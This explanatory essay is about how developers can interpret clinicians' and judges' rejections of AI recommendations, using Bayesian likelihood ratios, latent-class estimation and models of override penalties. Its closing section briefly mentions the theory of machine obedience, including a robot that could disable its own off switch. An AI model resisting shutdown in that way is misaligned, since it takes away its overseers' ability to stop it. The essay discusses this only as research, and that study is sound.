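# Learning from human-AI disagreement: what it means when an expert rejects a model's recommendation

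## What an expert's rejection is and what can cause it

Many AI systems advise experts who make the final decision. A program suggests a drug to a doctor, gives a judge a risk score or proposes a line of code to a programmer, and the expert either follows the advice or does something else. Researchers call the mismatch human-AI disagreement, and clinical and legal writers call the expert's departure from the advice an override. Research on overrides began about two decades ago with drug-safety alerts. Software now logs these decisions in large numbers. The logs could help improve the model, but they may not show why an expert rejected its advice. The model may have erred, the expert may have had information the model lacked, the model's objective may have differed from the expert's, or the expert may have been wrong.

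*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of a primary-care clinician managing a 67-year-old with heart failure. Software recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, originally a diabetes drug, which guidelines now recommend for heart failure. The clinician doesn't start it and refers the patient to a cardiologist. The software's advice is good on average. *Net effects of sodium-glucose co-transporter-2 inhibition in different patient groups* reports a 23% reduction in hospitalization for heart failure or cardiovascular death across eleven large trials.

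Singh and colleagues then imagine three clinicians who receive this recommendation. Clinician A, an experienced internist, checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, finds both in range and prescribes the drug. Clinician B is a nurse practitioner two years out of training. He knows the guidelines, but he has never started this drug on his own and doesn't trust himself to do it, so he refers the patient. Clinician C, also early in her career, accepts the recommendation because she accepts 95% of what the software proposes. Her habit is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

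Two of the three clinicians accept the drug, so a majority count favors it. That result is right by luck, because only A has weighed the drug against the patient's condition. B's refusal reflects something about B, and C might well have accepted a bad recommendation too. If 35 of 50 clinicians resemble B, the same count goes against a drug that helps, a failure that Singh and colleagues call suppression bias.

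### What ends up in the log

A recommendation is an action or judgement that a model proposes to a person who makes the final decision. An expert accepts a recommendation if they follow it, whether or not they examined it. They modify it if they follow part of it and change the rest, for instance by prescribing the recommended drug at a lower dose. They reject it if they saw it and did not follow it.

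Singh and colleagues want software to store seven things for each recommendation: the patient's condition, the recommendation itself, the response (accept, modify or reject), the action the clinician took, the clinician's identity, the payment and organisational setting, and the patient's outcome some weeks or months later. For an acceptance, the action repeats the recommendation, and no field shows whether anybody thought about it. For a modification, the record holds both versions, so comparing them shows how the clinician wanted to change the recommendation. How much can be learned from a rejection depends heavily on the action field.

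In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians work through real patient cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model called the AI Clinician advised them, choosing among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). If a log records only that a clinician rejected the recommendation, the learner can rule out one combination, but 24 remain. If the log also records what the clinician did instead, the learner can rank that action above the recommended one.

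An ignored suggestion carries even less information, because the clinician may not have judged it at all. Seven of the 24 clinicians never let the AI affect a decision, and in three of their 21 decisions they didn't even mention the recommendation, although it was on the screen. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because clinicians chose exactly the AI's treatment about 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% of the time when they didn't. The most common pattern, seen in 12 of the 24, was partial acceptance, which a log with only "accept" and "reject" can't record well. These clinicians accepted the fluids but not the vasopressor, disagreed with the dose, or agreed but waited. One would have started with fluids and added the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond.

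Logs from working clinics are harder to interpret. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,243 firings of an alert that urged primary-care doctors to treat high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The alert used fixed rules, not a learned model. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time. Their typed comments include "done", "managed by specialists" and a complaint from one doctor who had not yet met the patient, because the alert appeared as soon as anyone opened the chart. None of these comments is an objection to the treatment. Doctors who received the alert also placed orders in line with it more often than doctors who didn't (49.9% against 34.6%), and Samal and colleagues suspect that some did so outside the alert window. A doctor who appears to have rejected the recommendation may therefore have placed the recommended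 order elsewhere in the patient's record. In four cases, a doctor seems to have signed the alert's order by mistake.

Asking for reasons helps only if people give them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals, where staff selected no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode. They typed free text for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". A developer can learn little from such an entry except that someone wanted to close the window.

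### Five causes, and some that are missing

Singh and colleagues sort rejections by the source of the discrepancy, because each source calls for a different repair.

| Cause | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the clinician has private information, meaning facts about the case that the model cannot see | The patient reports not taking a medicine, and the chart doesn't mention it | Add the missing kind of fact to the model's inputs |
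| Judgement: same facts, different clinical opinion | An experienced internist refuses the SGLT2 inhibitor because the patient's potassium is 5.6 | Revise how the model scores treatments |
| Workflow: the clinician agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | There is no time to counsel the patient today; the clinician will do it next week | Leave the model alone and drop the case from its preference data |
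| Protocol: a local rule takes precedence | The clinic requires a cardiologist's sign-off | Add the rule to the model's description of the workplace |
| Capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | Clinician B has never started the drug and refers | Update the estimate of this clinician's skill, and offer support such as a dosing schedule |

Experts sometimes reject a recommendation because of context the model lacks. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* lists, among doctors' reasons for overriding drug alerts, that the patient had tolerated the drug before and that the allergy entry in the record was inaccurate. Eleven of the clinicians Sivaraman and colleagues observed wanted more bedside data, for example from raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluid would help. The AI Clinician had no access to such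 tests.

Capability is harder to identify as a cause, even for this one drug class. In *Barriers to SGLT2 inhibitor prescribing in primary care*, Dattani, Purssell and colleagues (2026) surveyed 109 primary-care professionals in England about prescribing these drugs for kidney disease. About three quarters supported their use in high-risk patients, but only 48.0% felt comfortable starting them, and the barrier named most often was lack of experience (38.5%). Dattani and colleagues attribute the gap to practical implementation, such as missing guidance and limited specialist support, and expressly not to a limit in the clinicians' capability, even though many of the respondents sound like Clinician B.

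A referral can have several causes at once. *Barriers to prescribing and insurance approval of SGLT2 inhibitors for heart failure* (Merdas, Abed and colleagues, 2026) found that 44.4% of 214 treating physicians in Jordan put off starting the drug until a cardiologist had seen the patient. Only about a third felt confident starting it without a cardiologist, which suggests that capability is one cause. Protocol is another, since 68.4% of the insurance physicians in the same study frequently or almost always demanded a cardiologist's documentation before approving the drug. A doctor could refer a patient for both reasons, and the log would show only one referral.

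Clinicians don't label their overrides by cause, so the software has to infer it. Singh and colleagues propose estimating the probability of each cause from four clues: what the clinician did instead, the clinician's past pattern, what more capable colleagues do with the same recommendation, and any stated reason. The framework comes from a company and grew out of a single deployment, and Singh and colleagues say its validation is still under way.

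The bigger problem is that the table has no row for a clinician who is wrong. The internist's patient had a high potassium, 5.6, and Singh and colleagues offer the refusal as a prime example of expert judgement. Yet *Early administration of SGLT2 inhibitors in hospitalized patients* cites pooled heart failure trials in which high potassium occurred in 6.1% of patients on an SGLT2 inhibitor and 7.2% on placebo. An average across trial patients doesn't settle what to do for someone whose potassium is already high, but it does make the internist's reason look weaker than the table implies. If the reason is bad, the prescribed repair builds the internist's mistake into the model.

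Elsewhere in their paper, Singh and colleagues warn that skilled clinicians may share a bias, and that their overrides for minority patients could lead the model to recommend differently for those patients without any clinical ground. The taxonomy alone would classify such an override as judgement. The paper's safeguard is to check the trained model against patient outcomes.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), which comes from outside the research on medical alerts, lists poor human decisions among the possible sources of disagreement. The others are facts the model can't observe and a "construct gap", where the outcome the model predicts differs from the goal the expert cares about. The paper also finds that observational data cannot separate these cases without further information, so rejections can't be sorted by cause from logs alone.

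Some errors occur because the expert overlooks something the AI has picked up. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024), a theoretical study, distinguishes these differences in attention from differences in comprehension, where the expert and the AI have the same facts but weigh them differently. In its model, an AI that points out an oversight always persuades the expert, but when they differ in comprehension, it persuades only an expert whose comprehension is sufficiently worse than the AI's. The study also includes career concern, a motive missing from Singh and colleagues' table. Relying on an AI sends a signal about the expert's own ability, so an expert may have reason to hold out. Payment can also give an expert a reason to hold out. Where clinics earn a fee for each service, a referral generates billable visits and reduces the clinician's perceived liability. Singh and colleagues discuss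 this at length, but they treat payment as a background condition and don't give it a separate row in their table.

An expert and a model can also agree on every fact but disagree about which mistake is worse. Suppose a model and a radiologist both put the chance of pneumonia at 20%. The model flags pneumonia only above 50%, so it does not flag this case. The radiologist regards a missed pneumonia as nine times as bad as a false alarm, so her break-even point is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and she diagnoses it. Retraining the model to give a higher probability would spoil a good estimate. If anything needs changing, it is the cut-off, and somebody has to decide whose weighing of the two errors should set it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes more generally between uncertainty about a fact, which calls for inquiry, and conflicting interests, which may call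 for negotiation.

The numbers in that example are invented, but real radiologists show the same lean. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, estimate that radiologists treat a missed pneumonia as worse than a false diagnosis. This leads the less skilled among them, reasonably, to diagnose on weaker evidence. So a low threshold may reflect a radiologist's values, limited skill, or both.

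### Failure to comply, or correction

How a developer interprets an unexplained rejection depends on what the developer already assumes. One assumption is that the expert has failed to comply. Singh and colleagues attribute this assumption to most research on medication alerts, which treats a high override rate as a fault to reduce. They also attribute it to the work behind the AI Clinician, in which a system learns a treatment policy from past records and a clinician's departure from that policy counts as evidence of clinician error. Singh and colleagues instead assume that the departure is a correction and that the model should learn from it.

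They describe the alert researchers as a little more alike than they are. Samal and colleagues looked for what was wrong with an alert by reading doctors' reasons for overriding it, and they concluded that it fired at a bad moment.

The sepsis study supports both sides. The AI Clinician sometimes proposed 75 mL of fluid over four hours, a dose that one participant compared to sprinkling water on the patient. The error came from how the model's designers had grouped doses into bins, and the clinicians were right to reject the advice. But clinicians also dismissed as nonsense some advice to start vasopressors early, although Sivaraman and colleagues point to some evidence that early use could help patients. Neither assumption is always right, since treating every departure as a failure would make Clinician C the ideal user, while treating every departure as a correction would let Clinician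 B teach the system to refer.

People who label data for machine learning have a similar debate about disagreements between human annotators. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that whether a disagreement is noise or signal depends on the task. If two annotators count the name "Susan" in a document and get different totals, at least one has made a mistake, and the difference is noise. If they disagree about whether a sentence is sexist, the difference reflects their experience and beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll would keep it as signal. A treatment decision usually has elements of both kinds of task.

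### How models learn from preferences

Treating a rejection as a correction borrows its machinery from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for fitting language models to human judgement. People see two outputs and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores how good an output or action is. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns a difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

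$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, and developers then tune the main model towards outputs that score well. A variant called direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model. In the clinic, B's rejection provides a ready-made pair that ranks referral above the drug. An acceptance provides a weaker pair, because it ranks the drug above whatever the clinician would otherwise have done, which nobody observed. The basic method counts every recorded choice equally, so B's referral lowers the drug's score as much as a heart-failure specialist's objection would.

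## How much a rejection should change a belief about the model

A learner has more reason to doubt the drug when a heart-failure specialist refuses it than when a clinician like B, who refers nearly every patient, does. We can calculate the difference from three quantities: the model's accuracy $a$, which is the share of its recommendations that are right; the chance $s$ that the expert rejects a wrong recommendation; and the chance $f$ that the expert rejects a right one.

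Take 1,000 recommendations from a model with $a = 0.9$, and an expert with $s = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$. The model gets 100 of them wrong, and the expert rejects 60 of those. It gets 900 right, and the expert rejects 90 of those as well. So 60 of her 150 rejections, or 40%, fall on a bad recommendation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

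$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{rejection}) = \frac{(1-a)s}{(1-a)s + af} = \frac{0.06}{0.06 + 0.09} = 0.40$$

This is a decent expert, six times as likely to reject bad advice as good. Even so, three in five of the recommendations she rejects are correct, and a learner that took every rejection as proof of a model error would be wrong about those.

If the model improves to $a = 0.99$ and the expert doesn't change, the model makes 10 errors in 1,000 and she rejects 6 of them. She also rejects 99 of the 990 good recommendations. Only 6 of her 105 rejections, about 6%, are now correct. To bring that figure back to 40% with the same $s$, she would have to cut her false rejections from one in ten good recommendations to about one in 110. It's hard to see how she could do that without better information, such as a bedside test result that isn't in the model's input. Her $s$ may also fall as the model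 improves, because developers may first fix the obvious errors, which experts catch most easily. If $s$ drops to 0.3, the 6% becomes 3%.

The $a$ in the formula should be the model's accuracy on the kind of case at hand. For the AI Clinician's badly grouped 75 mL doses, accuracy was far below the model's average, so a developer who used the average would dismiss a good objection.

A developer who doesn't know $s$ and $f$ can still calculate an upper limit on the share of rejections that catch an error. Experts can't reject more wrong recommendations than the model makes, so that share is at most $(1-a)$ divided by the rejection rate. In the study by Samal and colleagues, doctors overrode the blood-pressure alert 59.6% of the time. If the alert were right for nine patients in ten, at most 17% of those overrides would have caught a mistake.

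### Rejections against acceptances

A likelihood ratio separates what the expert's response adds from what the developer believed beforehand. For a rejection, the ratio is $s/f$, the number of times more probable a rejection is when the model is wrong than when it is right. For an acceptance, it is $(1-f)/(1-s)$, the number of times more probable an acceptance is when the model is right than when it is wrong. The developer multiplies the prior odds by the ratio. With $a = 0.9$, the odds that a recommendation is wrong start at 1 to 9. The expert's rejection has a ratio of 6, so the odds become 6 to 9, or the 40% chance given above. Her acceptance has a ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which raises the chance that the recommendation is right from 90% to about 95%.

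So her rejection is stronger evidence than her acceptance. It would take three acceptances from equally good colleagues, each judging independently, to cancel it. Two would fall just short, since together they change the odds by a factor of 2.25 squared, or about 5.1.

The table repeats the calculation for other invented experts, all with a model that is right 90% of the time.

| Expert | $s$ | $f$ | Ratio for a rejection | Ratio for an acceptance | Chance the model is wrong after a rejection |
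|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 2.25 | 40% |
| Careful, but too busy to act in one case in five | 0.68 | 0.28 | 2.4 | 2.25 | 21% |
| Accepts almost everything | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 1.09 | 36% |
| Rejects almost everything | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 2 | 10.5% |

The third row resembles Clinician C and her automation bias. Her acceptances provide almost no evidence, and about 19 of them would be needed to offset one of her rejections, even if each were independent. But her rejections are nearly as informative as the careful expert's. Her numbers are roughly those of a careful expert who examines one recommendation in six and clicks "accept" on the rest.

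The second row shows the effect of the workflow rejections from the previous section. In a fifth of cases, this expert rejects whatever the model proposes because there's no time to act on it. These rejections don't depend on whether the model is right, so they raise both $s$ and $f$ and lower the ratio for a rejection from 6 to 2.4. The ratio for an acceptance doesn't change, because this expert still accepts only what she has looked at. Careless acceptances would make acceptances less informative without affecting how informative rejections are.

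Some algebra turns this into a rule. If the expert does better than chance, so that $s > f$, a rejection outweighs an acceptance when

$$\frac{s}{f} > \frac{1-f}{1-s} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s + f < 1$$

At $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$, a rejection and an acceptance carry equal weight, with a ratio of 4 each. Experts who mostly go along with the model fall below the line, and their rejections should count for more than their acceptances. The reverse is true for habitual refusers, who fall above it. The last row of the table could be Clinician B, whose hundredth referral hardly matters, while a prescription from him would be informative. Some training rules give more weight to feedback from more competent clinicians, but a single weight per person can't express this difference between their rejections and acceptances.

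An expert who rarely rejects recommendations can miss most of the model's errors, even if each rejection is strong evidence of one. In 1,000 cases, the expert who accepts almost everything rejects 28 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong. The other 90 wrong recommendations are among the 972 she accepts. A developer who studies only her rejections will learn something from each one but miss 90% of the model's errors.

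### Why a better model has to disagree

These numbers suggest that a very accurate model should mostly stand its ground. They also mean that its value depends on what happens in a fairly small group of cases. A model is right either together with the expert or alone, and the same goes for the expert. Subtracting one accuracy from the other removes the cases in which both are right:

$$P(\text{model right}) - P(\text{expert right}) = P(\text{only the model right}) - P(\text{only the expert right})$$

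Suppose that a model is right in 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses and a doctor, working without it, in 85%. They might both be right in 79% of cases and both wrong in 4%. In the other 17% they disagree, with the model right in 11% and the doctor in 6%. If the doctor overrules the model in every disagreement, accuracy is 85%, the same as without the model. If the doctor always defers to the model, accuracy is 90%. A doctor who could tell which of them was right in each disagreement would reach 96%.

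Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, describe this as a central dilemma for medical algorithms. An algorithm can outperform a physician only by disagreeing with the physician, but physicians don't know how to use information that conflicts with what they already believe, even when it would lead them to the right answer. Marwaha and colleagues conclude that an algorithm must not only be accurate but also change physicians' minds when they are mistaken, and they suggest structured protocols for the exchange. The arithmetic supports their point that an algorithm has to disagree with physicians to outperform them. Their conclusion about changing physicians' minds needs a caution, because the doctor in the example above is right in 6 of every 17 disagreements, and an algorithm that simply became more persuasive would change the doctor's mind in those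 cases too.

When there are more than two options, an expert can be right to reject a recommendation and still choose badly. A doctor could correctly reject one of the AI Clinician's 25 combinations and pick another that was no better. A learner should therefore need more evidence to conclude that the expert's alternative was right than to conclude that the model's recommendation was wrong.

A model can also help when it and the expert would choose the same action. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and falsely flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's verdict is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, using separate evidence, the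 chance is 83.1%. Acting alone, each would have decided against treatment, but combining their evidence changes the decision. A learner could get nothing useful from this case if the log recorded only "treat" or "don't treat".

### Estimating the rates without an answer key

A developer can calculate $s$ and $f$ directly only if they know which recommendations were wrong, and often nobody does. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate each observer's error rates from the pattern of answers, even when the true answer is not available for any patient.

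The method is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call slow but sure. It starts with a guess about each patient, such as the majority opinion, provisionally treats that guess as true, and calculates how often each observer disagreed with it. It then revises the probability of each possible answer for each patient, giving more weight to the observers who now appear more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilise.

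For yes-or-no judgements, the method needs at least three observers, so one model and one doctor are too few unless the developer adds assumptions. Walter and Irwig (1988) set out the count in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. Two observers can produce four patterns of answers, and because the shares of the four must add up to 100%, the data supply only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence of the condition, and a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each observer. With three observers, the data supply seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

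In Walter and Irwig's example, three radiologists independently read chest X-rays of 1,692 men working in asbestos mines and mills, looking for pleural thickening, a scarring of the lining of the lungs. All three called 1,513 films clear and 34 abnormal, and they disagreed on the other 145. The method estimated the prevalence at 5.4% and the radiologists' miss rates at 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%. Treating the majority opinion as the truth gave miss rates of 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%, which made every radiologist look better at spotting thickening than the method did. The estimates are rough, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points on the first radiologist's miss rate.

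The same figures show why one $s$ and one $f$ per expert may not be enough. The first radiologist misses 23.5% of true cases but falsely reports thickening on only 1.1% of clear films. If a model had also read these films, and he had judged them without seeing its output, his rejection of a report of thickening would have a likelihood ratio of about 4, and his acceptance about 70. When the model reported a clear film, his rejection would have the ratio of about 70 and his acceptance about 4. He rarely sees thickening that isn't there, so his seeing it is strong evidence whether or not the model reported it. A developer who pooled both kinds of recommendation would get an average that fits neither.

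A developer with only one model and one group of doctors can make up for the shortage of observers by having both judge cases from two populations, one of which has a higher rate of the condition. The data then provide six numbers for estimating six unknowns. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* uses this method for two blood tests. The method assumes that each observer is equally accurate in both populations. That may hold for a blood test, but a doctor who moves from a specialist clinic to a general one may well change how readily she suspects the disease.

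### When the observers are not independent

Both approaches also assume that, given the patient's true condition, one observer's errors are independent of another's. Decision-support logs usually violate this assumption, because the clinician has typically seen the model's recommendation before responding and has often relied on the same chart data as the model.

Suppose a developer runs the Dawid-Skene method on the model, Clinician A and Clinician C, who copies the model in 95% of cases. When A disagrees with the model, she is almost always outnumbered two to one, so the method will tend to count her disagreement as an error. It will then rate the model and C as highly accurate and A as error-prone, even though only A examined the patient. Torrance (1994) found this pattern in simpler statistical settings, where the method understates the error rates of observers who depend on each other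 and overstates those of independent observers. She warns most strongly against using it where a condition is rare and false positives are frequent, which is common in screening.

The distortion can be large. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to succeed or fail together in sick patients. They ran 504 combinations of settings with 1,000 data sets each. A model that assumed independence overstated the sensitivity of the two linked tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and by up to about 40 points in the worst settings. The usual diagnostic checks identified the linked pair only 10% to 12% of the time, but pointed to the other two tests in half to two thirds of the data sets. A developer who relied on those checks would probably correct for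 the wrong dependence.

Counting the clinicians who refuse can mislead in the same way. If a clinician like B refuses 95% of bad recommendations and 90% of good ones, each refusal has a ratio of only 1.06. But the product of 35 such ratios is about 6.6, which is higher than the ratio for the careful expert's single rejection. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clinicians err independently. If all 35 refuse because none of them has had training on the drug, their refusals together provide roughly as much evidence as one.

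### How much evidence the expert and the model share

The rates above say how the expert behaves, but they don't explain where the expert's extra knowledge comes from. Amin and colleagues model that directly. They imagine a large pool of small clues about a patient, some of which the doctor has and some of which the AI has. Their overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has:

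$$\lambda = \frac{\text{AI clues that the doctor already has}}{\text{all AI clues}}$$

The AI's recommendation contains only information that is new to the doctor when $\lambda = 0$, and only information the doctor already had when $\lambda = 1$.

If the doctor could separate the new clues from the old, the AI's advice could never make her decisions worse on average. Amin and colleagues study a doctor who can't, and who treats the recommendation as an independent second opinion, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. If she has read a blood test and the AI's recommendation draws on the same test, she counts it twice. In their model, even a weak AI helps this doctor if $\lambda$ is below one half. Above one half, the AI makes her decisions worse unless it is accurate enough for its new clues to outweigh the double counting.

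The threshold has an exact form. Write $\tau_0$ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, $\tau_H$ for the precision of the doctor's own information and $\tau_A$ for the AI's, where precision is one divided by the variance. When $\lambda$ is above one half, the AI helps only if

$$\tau_A > (\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1)$$

With $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ both set to 1 and an overlap of two thirds, the AI must be at least two thirds as precise as the doctor to help. With an overlap above three quarters, the assisted doctor cannot beat both the unaided doctor and the AI alone, however precise the AI is.

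When the clues that the doctor and the model share are misleading, both make the same mistake, the doctor takes the match as confirmation, and the log records an acceptance. So $s$ is lowest on errors that come from shared evidence. These errors are the worrying ones for someone reading the log, because collecting more acceptances won't reveal them.

Amin and colleagues define overlap, $\lambda$, as the share of the model's clues that the doctor already uses. A developer who wants to learn from the doctor needs the share of the doctor's clues that the model already uses. The two can differ a lot. If the doctor has 10 clues, the model has 20 and they share 8, then $\lambda$ is 0.4, so most of the model's clues are new to the doctor. But the model already uses 8 of the doctor's 10 clues, so only the other two can add information about the patient.

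This also explains why rejections tend to become weaker evidence as models improve. Amin and colleagues show that $\lambda$ stays roughly constant while an AI draws more clues from the same accessible pool, such as the text of medical records. If the AI in the example had started with 10 clues at the same $\lambda$ of 0.4, the doctor would have had six that it lacked. With 20 clues, it lacks only two of hers. The doctor keeps her advantage on clues the AI can't reach at all, such as how the patient looks when walking into the room. A new sensor or kind of input would give the AI some of those too.

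The model is theoretical and assumes that clues follow a bell curve and that the doctor makes one specific mistake. The direction of the effect is easier to trust than the one-half threshold, which can't yet guide any particular hospital because Amin and colleagues leave measuring $\lambda$ in real clinics to future work.

### Why rational people would not stay in disagreement

Lasting disagreement is less strange than a theorem in Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) makes it look. Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior beliefs and revise them by Bayes' rule must assign an event the same probability if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The result holds even if they never share their evidence. If one person says 20% and a sensible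 colleague still says 70%, the colleague's view is itself evidence and should move the first person's estimate.

Doctors and models meet almost none of these conditions. Their priors differ because the doctor learned from a career of patients and the model was trained on a database. Doctors aren't perfect Bayesians, as correlation neglect shows. The estimates also seldom become common knowledge. The software may display a probability, but the doctor answers by pressing a button, and the model usually doesn't revise its estimate for this patient in response. A real exchange would need at least a second round, in which the doctor learns whether her objection changed the model's estimate.

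Aumann's theorem is also about beliefs, while a rejection is an action. The radiologist who diagnosed pneumonia at a probability of 20% agreed with the model about the probability but still rejected its recommendation, which would not contradict the theorem.

### When rejecting the model is risky for the expert

An expert's action can also part company with her belief because of what happens to people who overrule a machine and turn out to be wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who must jail or release a defendant. Jailing someone who would have behaved has a cost $c_I$. Releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime or miss court has a cost $c_{II}$. If the algorithm had advised jail, a release that goes wrong costs the judge an additional $\Delta$, which could be an audit, bad press or simply the sting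 of having ignored the advice. The judge then releases a defendant against the advice only if the risk is no higher than

$$\frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta}$$

If the two errors are equally bad and there is no penalty, the judge releases the defendant at any risk up to 50%. A penalty twice as bad as either error lowers that limit to 25%. A judge who puts the risk at 40% would have released the defendant without the penalty, but now follows the algorithm's recommendation to detain despite disagreeing with it.

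McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with an artificial case simple enough to solve exactly. Each defendant has two hidden scores between 0 and 1, and every combination is equally likely. The judge sees one score and the algorithm uses the other. The defendant offends if the two add up to 1 or more, and the algorithm recommends jail whenever its own score is above one half. A quarter of its jail recommendations are wrong. With the costs above, their example gives these results for defendants whom the algorithm recommends jailing.

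| | No penalty | Penalty of twice the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations the judge rejects | 25% | 12.5% |
| $s$, share of wrong recommendations rejected | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| $f$, share of right recommendations rejected | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| Likelihood ratio of a rejection | 9 | 21 |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Wrong final decisions | 12.5% | 15.6% |

The penalty halves the number of rejections and more than doubles the strength of each one as evidence. Acceptances become weaker evidence because they now include defendants whom the judge would rather have released, and the decisions get worse. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, in general, a higher penalty never reduces adherence or the expected loss to the public. As the penalty grows without limit, the judge deviates from the recommendation only when sure. In some settings, giving the judge any recommendation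 leaves the public worse off than giving none, because the judge's private information no longer affects the decision.

A low rejection rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is good. Two courts could run the same algorithm with equally able judges and report override rates of 25% and 12.5% only because the second investigates every override that goes wrong. A developer who estimated $s$ and $f$ in the first court and applied them in the second would put too little weight on the second court's rejections and too much on its acceptances. Experts can also reject too often, if they lose standing by agreeing with a machine. Some of their rejections then reflect no private information, so each one is weaker evidence against the model.

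McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should less often give the recommendation that judges are penalized for refusing, and should sometimes give none. When the algorithm is unsure, answering "don't know" removes the penalty and lets the judge decide using her own information. Decisions made without a recommendation also show a learner what the expert would have done unprompted, a benefit the paper doesn't discuss.

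### Predicted disagreement is a poor guide to where experts help

In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) found that sending experts to the cases where they are most likely to disagree with the model works badly in peer review. The approach seems natural if experts are useful only where they differ from the model.

One study split the judgement of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the rigour of its claims. GPT-5-mini, an inexpensive language model, scored all ten for up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The study then combined these scores with human judgements on only a few aspects to predict each paper's average reviewer score on a scale of 1 to 10. The average error was about 0.70 points with the AI's scores alone, and 0.48 with human judgements on all ten aspects.

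Tan and colleagues derived a rule for choosing which aspects to send to humans. It multiplies how much of the human judgement the AI's scores fail to predict by how much that unpredicted part matters for the final score. With three human judgements, the rule came within 0.013 points of a full human review for all three language models they tried. With two, choosing the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement gave an error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the rule's, a large loss when the whole benefit of human review is around 0.2. Choosing aspects at random did about as badly.

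A large gap between an AI's scores and reviewers' scores can be perfectly predictable. Suppose an AI rates the clarity of every paper two points too high but ranks the papers as reviewers would. It disagrees with the reviewers every time, but nobody needs to ask them, because subtracting two points corrects the error. A score that hardly varies from paper to paper is much less useful, even if its average is about right, because it doesn't help separate good papers from bad ones. GPT-5-mini's direct verdicts were nearly as uniform. It recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected.

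Rejections in a clinic can be predictable in the same way. If every doctor refuses the 75 mL dose, the developer learns from the first few refusals that the dose groups need fixing, and learns almost nothing from the next thousand. When the same doctors occasionally reject advice they normally follow, the rejection deserves more attention, provided the treatment matters for the patient.

The evidence has clear limits. Another language model extracted the "human judgements" from existing reviews, and the scores that the method had to predict came from the same reviews, which inflates the results. To check for this, Tan and colleagues took the judgements from one reviewer and the target score from the others, and two well-chosen aspects still recovered 86% to 94% of the available improvement. But the target was reviewers' opinion of a paper, so the study can't show whether more human input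 improved any decision. It also covers only disagreement that a system predicts before asking anyone, whereas a doctor who has rejected a recommendation has supplied information that no forecast contained.

Tan and colleagues recommend two safeguards for using such a rule: full human review of a random sample of cases, and asking for the human's judgement before showing the AI's rationale. A hospital that did both would also remove one source of dependence from its Dawid-Skene estimates, because its doctors would answer before the model could influence them. The doctors' and the model's errors could still be correlated, because both would be reading the same charts.

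## When a system should comply with a veto and what it should learn from it

Whether a system should obey a veto, meaning a rejection that stops it from doing what it proposed, is a separate question from how much it should revise its estimate of what is right. When Clinician B declines to start the SGLT2 inhibitor, the software should leave the decision with him because the clinic gave him the authority to make it. But it should learn almost nothing about the drug from his refusal, because he refers nearly every patient.

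Preference training blurs this distinction when it turns every refusal into a ranked pair. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates the two in a formal model, where the human's message has one part for her preferences among actions and another for the command to shut down. A doctor who clicks "reject" sends only the command, so the software has to infer the preferences.

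Researchers developed the theory of obedience for machines that can act, such as a robot that could disable its own off switch. Obedience is hardly an issue for software that can only display advice, but the theory becomes relevant once that software can place an order or edit a file.
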